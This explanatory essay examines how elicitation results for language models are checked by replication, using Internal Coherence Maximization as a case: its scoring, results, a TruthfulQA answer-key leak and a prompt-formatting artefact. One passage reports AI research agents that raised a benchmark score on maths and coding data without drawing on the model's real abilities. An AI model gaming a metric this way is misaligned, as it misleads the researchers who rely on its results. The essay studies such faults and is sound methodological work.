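# Replicating elicitation results on a different base model with separate code

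## Elicitation results and the kinds of replication

An elicitation result is a finding that some method draws out an ability or knowledge that a language model already had. When such a result looks too good to be true, one check is to have another person repeat the experiment on a different base model (a language model that has only been pretrained), with separately written code. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports this check for Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for getting a model to label data without any human labels. The check was done because ICM's scores were suspiciously close to those from training on the correct answers.

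### What a base model knows and what it shows

In pretraining, a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A base model has had no post-training. Wen and colleagues apply the term strictly, excluding models that have had any fine-tuning on demonstrations, reinforcement learning from human feedback or on outcomes, or other post-training.

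A model that predicts text well has to learn a good deal about what the text describes. For example, predicting the last line of a worked sum is easier for a model that can do the sum. But pretraining rewards the likely continuation, and the likely continuation of a question may not be the right answer. On a web page, the next line might be another question or a wrong guess. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the base version of GPT-4 is good at generating text like its pretraining data but "does not readily follow instructions". A zero-shot prompt, which contains no solved examples, can therefore badly understate what the model knows.

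Zero-shot prompting can greatly understate what a base model can do. Wen and colleagues gave Meta's Llama base models a heavily optimised zero-shot prompt and got 60% on TruthfulQA (judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions), 50% on Alpaca (choosing the better of two assistant replies) and 48% on GSM8K (judging solutions to school maths problems), all of which they describe as close to guessing. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) likewise found that zero-shot LLaMA-2 13B performed near the random baseline. Once the prompt included examples, the base model's performance correlated significantly with that of an instruction-tuned model.

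Some evidence comes from a model's internal activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares two ways of getting the same classification out of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes, simple linear classifiers applied to the model's activations, got all three parts of the classification right 94.0% of the time. Asking the model directly, with four examples in the prompt, got all three right 68.0% of the time. This is one narrow task, and a probe also learns from its own training, so I would not attribute the whole 26-point gap to knowledge that the model was failing to express.

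### Three ways of eliciting

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question, without changing the model's weights. The examples show the model what sort of document it is continuing. Part of the benefit doesn't depend on their answers, so *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) includes a few-shot prompt with randomly assigned labels as a baseline.

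Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on pairs of inputs and outputs. Wen and colleagues, for instance, made three passes over their training data, which had 2,560 examples for TruthfulQA. The labels can come from people, an answer key or the model itself. A method that uses no labels from people or an answer key, such as ICM, counts as unsupervised elicitation.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When a program computes the reward by checking the answer, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR is less obviously elicitation, since the model might be learning something new from the rewards. The argument that it is elicitation relies on pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wen and colleagues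 cite earlier work in which base models matched or beat their post-trained versions on pass@k once k was large enough. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts shifts probability towards solutions the model could already reach, without widening the range of problems it can solve.

"Elicitation" is therefore a claim about where an ability came from, and a rise in accuracy does not establish it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical zero-shot scores, and that accuracy can improve with more data in both cases. Their proposal is to measure how much information the training put into the model:

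excess description length = (sum of the losses on the n training examples, each taken just before the model trains on it) − n × (average test loss of the final model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with a model that learns as it goes. The second is the number of bits the finished model would still need to encode the labels of n fresh examples. The difference measures, in bits, the predictive structure that the weights absorbed. A big improvement from few absorbed bits suggests that the model mostly had the ability already. Donoway and colleagues also distinguish learning the format of an answer, which appears as an early transient in training, from acquiring the ability to find the answer. A base model may gain many points by starting to reply "True" or "False" when asked to, without knowing anything more.

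### Baseline, ceiling and gap recovered

An accuracy of 90% means little until one knows what the model scores without the method and what it could score at best. The baseline is the first of these, usually a zero-shot prompt on the same model. The ceiling is the score after prompting or training with golden labels, the benchmark's own correct answers. Gap recovered places the method between them:

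gap recovered = (method score − baseline score) / (ceiling score − baseline score)

If the baseline is 60%, the method reaches 90% and the ceiling is 92%, the method gains 30 of a possible 32 points, a fraction of 0.94. A value of 0 means the method did not improve on the baseline, and 1 means it did as well as the correct answers would have. These numbers are close to the TruthfulQA results from Wen and colleagues, who report 60% zero-shot, 90.9% for their method and 92.0% for golden labels.

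The measure comes from Burns and colleagues, who call it performance gap recovered (PGR). They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new data, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. Their baseline is the small model's score, and their ceiling is the large model's score when trained on correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% once they added a term to the training loss that favoured confident predictions. These figures aren't comparable with a gap recovered that uses a zero-shot prompt as its baseline, although both run from 0 to 1.

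The fraction is also sensitive to its end points. If a better zero-shot prompt raises the baseline in the example from 60% to 85%, the method still scores 90%, but gap recovered drops to 5/7, or 0.71. If the baseline instead stays at 60% and a badly tuned training run leaves the ceiling at 88%, gap recovered is 30/28, or 1.07, and the method appears to beat training on the correct answers. Narrow gaps also make the result noisier. A one-point change in the method's accuracy changes gap recovered by 0.03 when the gap is 32 points wide and by 0.14 when it is 7. Gap recovered is hard to interpret without the three underlying scores.

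### Why these results are easy to get wrong

If a researcher tried to teach a model something new and accuracy rose from 60% to 90% without any labels, she would look for a bug. In elicitation, the hypothesis predicts this jump. If the model already has the ability, a small intervention should bring it out all at once and raise the score to near the ceiling. But several kinds of experimental fault can produce the same result. An artefact is an effect produced by such a fault rather than by the claimed cause.

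The most direct fault is leakage, where information about the correct answers reaches the method through the data or the code. For example, a script that builds prompts might read a file that still contains the label column. The method would then appear to elicit answers from the model that actually came from the file.

With contamination the code can be perfect. The test questions or their answers were in the model's pretraining data, and the method retrieves a memory of them. In a sense the model did "already know", which makes this one awkward, but what it knew was the test. (Burns and colleagues use the similar phrase "pretraining leakage" for something broader: pretraining text is full of humans performing at human level, which may make human-level abilities artificially easy to elicit.)

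A badly prompted baseline fools people in the other direction. The method's 90% is real, and the 60% is too low.

The dataset can also contain shortcuts, which are patterns that correlate with the right answer but are unrelated to the ability in question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to search for training methods that would raise PGR. On a chat-preference dataset, the agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The researchers excluded their maths and coding datasets from the search because the agents found various ways to score well on them without drawing on the strong model's latent abilities.

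Even an experiment with none of these faults can overstate how well its method works. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are too easy because truth is their most conspicuous feature, correct and incorrect examples come in equal numbers, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties, and no technique they tried did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Repeating an experiment on its original dataset cannot reveal this problem, even if everything else changes.

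### Four ways to repeat an experiment

The two changes that matter most here, new code and a new base model, are independent of each other, so there are four combinations.

| | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same code** | Rerun | Replication on a second model |
| **Different code** | Reimplementation | Reimplementation on a second model |

If the imaginary 90% came from a script that left the correct label in each prompt, a rerun would give 90% again because it repeats the fault. The rerun would still be useful, since it can show that the number was not due to one lucky random seed. Running the same script on a second model would probably give a high score too, because most models can copy an answer from the prompt. A reimplementation by someone who never looked at the script would most likely lack the fault, and the score would fall back towards 60%.

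If the code was fine but the first model had memorised the test, the rerun and the reimplementation would both come out at 90%. Only a different base model might reveal the problem, and only if it had not memorised the test from the same web pages.

Reimplementing the method on a second model guards against both faults in one experiment, and the ICM coauthor used this combination. If the score falls, however, the experimenter cannot tell from that one run whether the new code or the new model was responsible.

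Besides the code and model, a replication can keep or change the people, dataset, golden labels, prompts, training settings and scoring code. The people can also partly overlap. People tend to forget the scoring code because it feels like part of the benchmark. Anything carried over can contain a fault that makes both the original and the replication wrong in the same way. For example, Canavan and colleagues ran their own study of elicitation methods, but took their GSM8K candidate solutions from Wen and colleagues and filtered them to one correct and one incorrect solution per question. Fabien Roger is an author of both papers. These overlaps aren't criticisms of the study, but they show why a description of a replication as "independent" needs to specify whether that applies to its code, data, people or model.

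When a replication changes many things at once, a null result is hard to interpret. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' better ideas on Sonnet 4.0, using a different preference dataset and their production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's preferences properly, but the new model, data or infrastructure could also explain the result.

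### The official words conflict

Readers who look up "reproducibility" and "replication" will find definitions that disagree. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose journals put badges on papers that pass such checks, had adopted nearly the reverse in 2016. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words, after discussions with a standards body, to match other sciences. "Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result with the authors' own artifacts, and "replicated" that a different team got it with artifacts developed completely independently.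 Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 belong to the old scheme. (An "artifact" for ACM is a digital object such as a program or a dataset, nothing to do with the artefacts above.)

The ACM and National Academies definitions still differ after the swap. Someone who writes new code and runs it on the same public benchmark has replicated the result by ACM's wording, provided the original authors did not create the benchmark. By the National Academies' wording, this is not reproducibility, because the code is new, and it is hardly replicability either, unless the model's new outputs count as new data. ACM also requires a different team, which excludes coauthors, while the National Academies allow the same investigators in the same lab to attempt a replication. Neither scheme has a separate word for changing the base model, which is one of the two changes in the check discussed here.

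The names in the grid avoid this dispute because they describe what changed. "Replication" alone is the general term for repeating an experiment with different code, a different base model, or both, and does not include reruns.

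## Internal Coherence Maximization: a result its authors doubted, and how it was checked

Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, released Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in June 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. ICM has a base model label each training example True or False. The researchers then either fine-tune the same model on those labels or put the labeled examples in its prompt, and score the resulting model on separate test questions.

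ICM's best-known predecessor is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns, later a coauthor of ICM, introduced with three colleagues in 2022. CCS works on a model's activations. It turns each claim into two prompts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains a linear probe to give the two confident and opposite scores. It needs no labels because it relies on the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true. But other properties also flip between opposite answers, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS could end up sorting statements by whether they agreed with a character described in the prompt. ICM also uses consistency, but adds a second requirement that its authors hoped would identify the right concept.

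### How ICM labels a dataset

Every task becomes a list of claims to mark True or False. A GSM8K item has a maths problem, a proposed solution, and the unfinished sentence "I think this Claim is". An Alpaca item has a request, two replies, and the claim that one reply is more helpful and harmless than the other.

ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together. The main measure of fit is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, puts all the other labelled examples into the prompt, and records the log probability that the base model gives to the hidden label. Repeating this for every example and adding up the results gives

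P(D) = Σ log p(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples)

where D is the labelled dataset. A log probability is never above zero, so a P(D) close to zero means that each label follows almost certainly from the others. Labels that track one concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, should predict each other better than a jumble of labels would.

Unfortunately, so would a column of identical labels. If every example in the prompt says True, the model will predict True for the next one whatever the claim is. Wen and colleagues therefore add logical consistency, a count I(D) of label pairs that contradict each other. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be True if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" can't be True alongside "B is better than A". The whole score is

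U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is rejecting too many labels.

Four examples are enough to show how the score behaves. Suppose a dataset contains these claims about replies A, B, C and D: "A beats B", "B beats A", "C beats D" and "D beats C". A and C are the better replies in their pairs. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the four labels in each row have the same probability.

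| Labels, in that order | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False (correct) | 0.8 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| True, False, False, True (half right) | 0.5 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| False, True, False, True (all reversed) | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |

The correct labels score far higher than the half-right ones, which follow no pattern. They also score higher than the reversed ones, but only because the wording of the task favours them. "Which reply is worse" is also a coherent concept, and a model given the reversed labels might learn it. The last row scores highest, even though it contains two contradictions. I(D) counts each contradiction twice, once in each direction, but with α at 50, the resulting penalty of 4 is small beside the gain in predictability.

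Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximising U(D) alone still left many inconsistencies, so their search also repairs contradictions directly. When two labels conflict, it tries the combinations that the consistency rule allows and chooses the one with the highest score.

The search can't try every possible labelling, because a dataset of N examples has 2^N of them. It borrows from simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad moves early on so as not to get stuck:

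1. Pick a few examples, typically 8, and label them at random.
2. Choose another example, with a strong preference for one that is logically tied to examples already labelled. It may be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the base model finds most probable, with the current labelled examples in the prompt.
4. Repair any contradictions, then recompute U(D).
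5. Keep the change if U(D) went up. If it went down by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

With the published settings, the search keeps a change that lowers U(D) by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. The number of examples labelled at the start also matters. With none, the base model has no examples to base its predictions on, but labelling the whole dataset at the start, either randomly or with zero-shot predictions, often left the search stuck in a poor solution.

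### The results

Wen and colleagues report these test accuracies, in per cent. The gender task is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Base model | Test examples | Zero-shot | ICM | Compared with | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,971 | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden labels) | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,000 | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden labels) | 0.97 |
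| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 933 | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) | 1.16 |
| Author gender | Llama 3.1 70B | not given | about 65 | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden labels) | 0.95 |

On TruthfulQA, the difference between ICM and the correct answers is 11 test items out of 1,000. Alpaca's training set has one human judgement per example, whereas its test labels are the majority vote of four people. The 65.5% is therefore the score from training on noisy labels, and the value above 1 does not mean that ICM beat a true ceiling. The 2.5-point lead is also only about 23 items.

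The gender task tests an ability that the model has and people mostly lack. Five annotators scored 60% on a sample of 100 test examples, far below the model's score with either kind of label. On the other three datasets, CCS did much worse than ICM, with 67.0% on GSM8K, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues reported its score for the most favourable probe direction.

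Model size also mattered. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the 8B Llama model and caught up only at 70B, as one would expect if the method draws on what the model already knows.

The paper's most ambitious claim, about a chat assistant, differs between its two versions. In the 2025 version, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 examples from the data used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on them, and used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 examples. The final unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% on the RewardBench test, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, as judged by another Anthropic reward model. Both assistants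 were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

The 2026 revision switches the assistant to Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model trained on ICM labels slightly beat the one trained on human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did worse on average on Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference came largely from two hard test sets, where most reward models were near chance and the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 0.66. ICM can't supply an ability that the base model lacks, but the human labels apparently could here.

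### The authors' three checks

Wen and colleagues write that the findings at first seemed "clearly too good to be true". They worried that they had accidentally trained on the real labels, so they took three steps to address this.

The researchers reran the experiment several times on different datasets. This makes a lucky run an unlikely explanation and is evidence against a fault in a single data file. It does little to rule out a fault in the shared code, which would be present in every run.

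The most direct check was to copy the dataset into a new file without the labels and run ICM on that. If the search had been reading the answers from a label column, the scores should have collapsed. This check can't rule out an answer stored under another name, for example in a field that the researchers had derived from the labels earlier and kept because they did not think of it as a label.

Finally, a coauthor independently replicated the findings on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with a different codebase. This makes it less likely that the results came from a bug in the original code or from something specific to Llama, such as how it splits text into tokens. Of the three checks, only this one could have exposed a coding error that nobody had thought to look for.

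It is hard to judge how much the replication did expose, because neither version of the paper gives its scores or lists its datasets. The nearest published numbers are the reward-model results on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the revision's appendix, but Wen and colleagues don't present those as the replication. If the coauthor did repeat GSM8K, the scoring may not have been entirely separate either, because Wen and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help decide which solutions were correct. A Claude model would then have been scored partly against another Claude model's judgements.

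Wen and colleagues discuss contamination separately in the revision. They can't inspect Llama's pretraining data, so they argue against it indirectly. They point out that Llama's zero-shot scores are close to guessing, that their True-or-False format differs from the original benchmarks, and that Llama models, unlike Qwen models, don't improve on benchmarks when trained with random rewards. The Qwen comparison is useful evidence. The low zero-shot scores are weaker evidence, because a prompt that fails to bring out what a model understands could also fail to bring out what it has memorised.

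### Two controls that tested the explanation

Besides checking for mistakes, Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM failed where it should. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun". The "correct" answer was always the sun poem, but the task description only asked which poem was better, so knowledge of poetry would not reveal the preference. ICM on Llama 70B did no better than random guessing.

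This is good evidence against ordinary leakage, because a script that leaked the answers would probably have leaked them here too and produced a high score. But the control can only detect faults that the poem task shares with the real tasks, so it would have missed a fault specific to TruthfulQA. The result also shows a limit of the method, which can only find concepts that are already prominent for the model.

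The other control tested whether models can tolerate a certain number of wrong labels, in which case any labels of similar accuracy would work as well as the golden ones. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. In many-shot prompts, ICM's labels did substantially better. The researchers suspect that ICM's mistakes are consistent with the model's own understanding of the task, so the labels still point to a single concept, unlike labels with random mistakes.

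*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result from applying ICM to the values of different groups, such as people in different countries. ICM labels matched golden labels in few-shot prompts on all four datasets (averaging 71.7% against 71.2% on a set of international survey questions), while less coherent labels of equal accuracy did worse. However, there was no significant gain over zero-shot prompting for Nigeria or Russia, and performance for Brazil dropped.

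Neither version of this control compares ICM with other ways of having a model label its own data. Labels from a method that uses much less compute would also contain the model's own mistakes, and might work just as well. A later study tested whether they do.

### The January 2026 follow-up

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues broke ICM into its parts and tried the simpler ones by themselves. Fabien Roger, who supervised the work, had given feedback on the first version of the ICM paper and is an author of the revision. The study used the same datasets and Llama models, with similar training settings.

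The simplest method was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, half True and half False. Depending on the dataset, this recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with golden labels. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of few-shot prompting with golden labels, apparently because the model mostly needed to see what the task looked like.

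On GSM8K, which was harder, few-shot prompts with random labels reached about 61% and stopped improving after four examples, while prompts with sixteen golden labels reached about 68%. To close this gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, which involves no search and no score to maximise. They had the model label some examples zero-shot, then put a sample of those predictions into prompts as if they were correct. The model used these prompts to label a new batch, and those labels went into longer prompts. When they also corrected logical contradictions after each round, bootstrapping recovered 83–100% of the gap in few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning with the same method recovered 91–99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on golden labels.

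These results depend on a small training set. Wen and colleagues had used 2,000 to 2,600 examples per dataset, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many available. With around 30,000 examples, training on golden labels gained about ten more points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within one or two passes over the data. Shrivastava and colleagues think the model was learning something new in the larger runs. They did not test ICM at that size.

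Shrivastava and colleagues did try to run ICM itself using the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would be cheating, because finding the peak requires the correct labels. The ICM authors confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues.

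The amount of computation was a further obstacle. ICM has to recompute the probability of every label it has assigned so far each time it decides on a new one. With Llama 70B, 256 examples took hours on four H200 graphics processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. The original paper had made the computation look much smaller by reporting an average of 2.0 to 3.9 "forward passes" (single runs of the model) per example. The revision gives the same numbers as "iterations", each of which needs many forward passes.

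#### The TruthfulQA leak

The most awkward finding concerns TruthfulQA, which has several answers to each question. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes the consistency rule as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being True. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments used a different rule, which came from the answer key. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed.

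The rule specifies which answers must share a label, but not whether that label is True or False. Shrivastava and colleagues use the example of a question asking for the biggest European city that isn't home to a national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label, so the rule allows only two options: all four are True or all four are False. If the model can recognize that one is wrong, the other three must be labeled False too. Only one city can be the biggest, so the all-True option will also tend to look less coherent.

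By a rough calculation, this effect could improve the labels by about 15 points without any new knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model's judgements of single answers are correct 75% of the time, its errors are independent, and each question has five answers. The rule turns the five judgements into one choice, and a simple majority of them would get that choice right about 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true effect would be smaller.

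An ablation by Wen and colleagues suggests that the leak had a limited effect. When they removed logical consistency, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse. The leak works through the consistency rule, so removing the rule should also remove the leak. If that is right, the leak cannot explain most of the rise from 60% to 90.9%, although it could easily explain why the final score was so close to the score with golden labels.

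#### The trailing space

The prompts from the ICM code ended in a space. Llama usually treats a space as the beginning of the next word, but treats a space before a number as separate. Its training text therefore rarely contains a separate space followed by a word. After "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with a space at the end it is more likely to continue with a number.

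When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, zero-shot accuracy improved a little and prompts with random labels improved more. The space had therefore made the baselines look worse than they were. It may also have affected the control with randomly flipped labels. On Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues found that entirely random labels were about as good as golden ones in few-shot prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' finding that labels as accurate as ICM's were substantially worse. The space and the much longer prompts could each be part of the reason, but nobody has rerun that control.

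On the gender task, the follow-up's zero-shot score was about 75%, compared with 65% in the original paper, and its score with golden labels was about 78%, compared with 80%. The gap that a method could recover shrank from 15 points to about 3. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the prompt format caused the difference but are not sure.

### What remains of the ICM result

The ICM paper in effect claims that base models can get this close to golden labels without supervision, that ICM achieves this, and that it works because of mutual predictability. Since 2025, the evidence has strengthened for some of these claims and weakened for others.

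The claim about base models is well supported. Simpler methods with better prompts reached almost the same scores on GSM8K and Alpaca, and on the gender task bootstrapping was enough to match few-shot prompting with golden labels. The TruthfulQA result is less certain because the best simple method also used the leaking rule, although bootstrapping without the rule still moved the model towards the golden-label score. The claim holds for training sets of about 2,000 examples, but the same study found that it failed for larger ones.

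The claim about the algorithm is less well supported. Shrivastava and colleagues tried the released code on two datasets, and it did not reproduce the labels. But Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei had better results when they applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used four base models, including Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. On a sample of everyday moral claims, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. With Mistral, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on scenarios about commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. So ICM can work with models other than Llama and for people outside the original team, but a new user can't count on it.

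Their study is less informative about how much ICM adds. It has no baseline with random labels or bootstrapping, and for the comparison with human labels they fine-tuned a chat model instead of the base model. A few arbitrary examples might have produced some of the same gain.

The explanation that ICM works through mutual predictability has been weakened most, because the simple methods come close to golden labels without optimising it. Roger had been enthusiastic at first. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum announcement, he reported recovering about 100% of the gap with a linear probe based on a similar idea. After the follow-up, he added that he was "now more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The probe had performed about as well as CCS, an older method, on those datasets. Another commenter who had been replicating ICM thought that consistency mattered much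 more, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts.

Wen and colleagues had argued the opposite, that mutual predictability was the most important term and consistency mainly prevented degenerate solutions. The follow-up doesn't quite refute them. Bootstrapping chooses each new label based on existing ones, which tends to make the labels predictable from each other even without an explicit term for it. But the explicit score and the compute-intensive search to maximize it no longer look necessary.

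The revised ICM paper offers some support for this reading. Wen and colleagues introduce a variant for long inputs and large datasets. It labels everything zero-shot, splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one part, and relabels the part left out. It resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction. They present this as an approximation of mutual predictability, but it has no annealing and never calculates U(D), so in practice it is close to bootstrapping with consistency.

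### Could the original checks have found these problems?

Wen and colleagues designed their checks to find accidental training on the labels, but the follow-up mostly found other things. The paper gives too little detail about the checks to settle the matter, so the following is inference.

The TruthfulQA leak comes closest to what they feared. Whether the label-free copy could have caught it depends on how the code stored the groups of answers. If the code worked them out from the label column during the run, deleting the column would have caused an error or changed the result. But Shrivastava and colleagues mention that the data points carry identifiers showing which combinations of labels are allowed. A copy that dropped the labels but kept those identifiers would have preserved the leak, and the run would have looked normal. Rerunning on other datasets wouldn't have helped either, because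 the rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't use the answer key.

The coauthor's replication had a better chance of detecting the problem. Someone who wrote a new consistency rule from the published description would not have used golden labels, and a lower score on TruthfulQA might have revealed it. But that would have required the replication to include TruthfulQA and not reuse the prepared data file with its identifiers.

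The trailing space could have gone unnoticed even in a good replication. A coauthor writing new prompts for Claude might not have typed it, or it might not have mattered for Claude. ICM would still have scored well, and the replication would have counted as a success. To find the fault, the coauthor would have had to compare the baselines and ask why the Llama ones were so low.

No one outside the team tested the unstable code by downloading the released version and running it on the original data. A working second codebase is not evidence that the first one works for other people. The released code may also differ from what the authors ran.

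Replicating the complete method, however independently, could not have tested the explanation. If bootstrapping and consistency account for most of ICM's performance, ICM will succeed on any model and in any correct codebase, because it includes both. Testing the explanation required testing the method's components separately, as the follow-up did.

### Harder datasets

All of these experiments used the kind of test data that Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the follow-up's, consider too easy. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM on their harder datasets from early 2026. The closest method they tested was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, and they also tested CCS and other probes. Applying their results to ICM therefore requires assuming that it behaves like these simpler, related methods.

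In one set of experiments on GSM8K, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, one of which, chosen at random, had an irrelevant feature added. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the more salient a feature is in the model, the more likely an unsupervised method is to find it instead of the truth.

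The same thing happened with political statements, where the distraction, political leaning, was already in the data. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This is a more dangerous form of the sun-poem problem because the labels were coherent but tracked the wrong property. ICM's labels for the poems were no better than chance, which anyone with an answer key would notice at once.

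Unbalanced training data hurt performance when the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a safe example above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. With training data that was 99% or 100% safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated easy task (which of two numbers is larger) reached 0.87 on Llama 70B but 0.67 on the 8B model. Imbalance did not hurt CCS on GSM8K, where the method did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

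They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every unsupervised method was about equally confident about both. The blog version of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

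The researchers could see each of these failures because they had golden labels for testing. Unsupervised elicitation is meant for questions where nobody has such labels. On those questions, a method that has settled on the wrong concept could keep producing consistent, confident labels for a long time before anyone found out.

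## Signs that a result is too good, and the checks to run first

Repeating an elicitation experiment with new code on a second base model can take almost as much work as the original experiment. Many faults take less work to find, and a replication would miss some of them anyway, such as the stray space that lowered ICM's baselines. A replication is worth doing when a result still looks suspicious after some quicker checks.

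### Warning signs

Storytelling with Data's *interesting data is probably wrong* attributes a rule known as Twyman's law to Tony Twyman, a pioneer of audience research for British television and radio: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." The rule works because large errors are usually more common than large effects. Suppose that out of 100 experiments, 5 have a bug that adds 30 points and 1 has a method that really adds that much. A 30-point gain then has a 5 in 6 chance of coming from a bug. A bug is probably less likely in elicitation, where a base model with a hidden ability really can improve by that much.

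One sign is a score close to the ceiling from a method that used no labels. Golden labels teach a model both the task and the benchmark's conventions, such as how vague an answer can be before it counts as wrong. A method without labels can't learn those conventions, so it should fall a little short. ICM nearly matched golden labels on TruthfulQA, and its consistency rule there turned out to contain information from the answer key.

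A gain that barely depends on the quality of the training signal is also suspicious. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, by RLVR and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding only incorrect answers added 24.1, and rewarding by coin flip added 21.4. Since the coin flip produced about three quarters of the gain, the correct answers can't be responsible for most of it.

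A gain from random rewards doesn't have to mean there is a bug. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on a choice between two actions with the same average reward, the model drifted towards whichever one it already preferred, which did not happen with a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model and can amplify habits from pretraining. So the gain may be real, but a paper would still be wrong to credit it to the reward signal.

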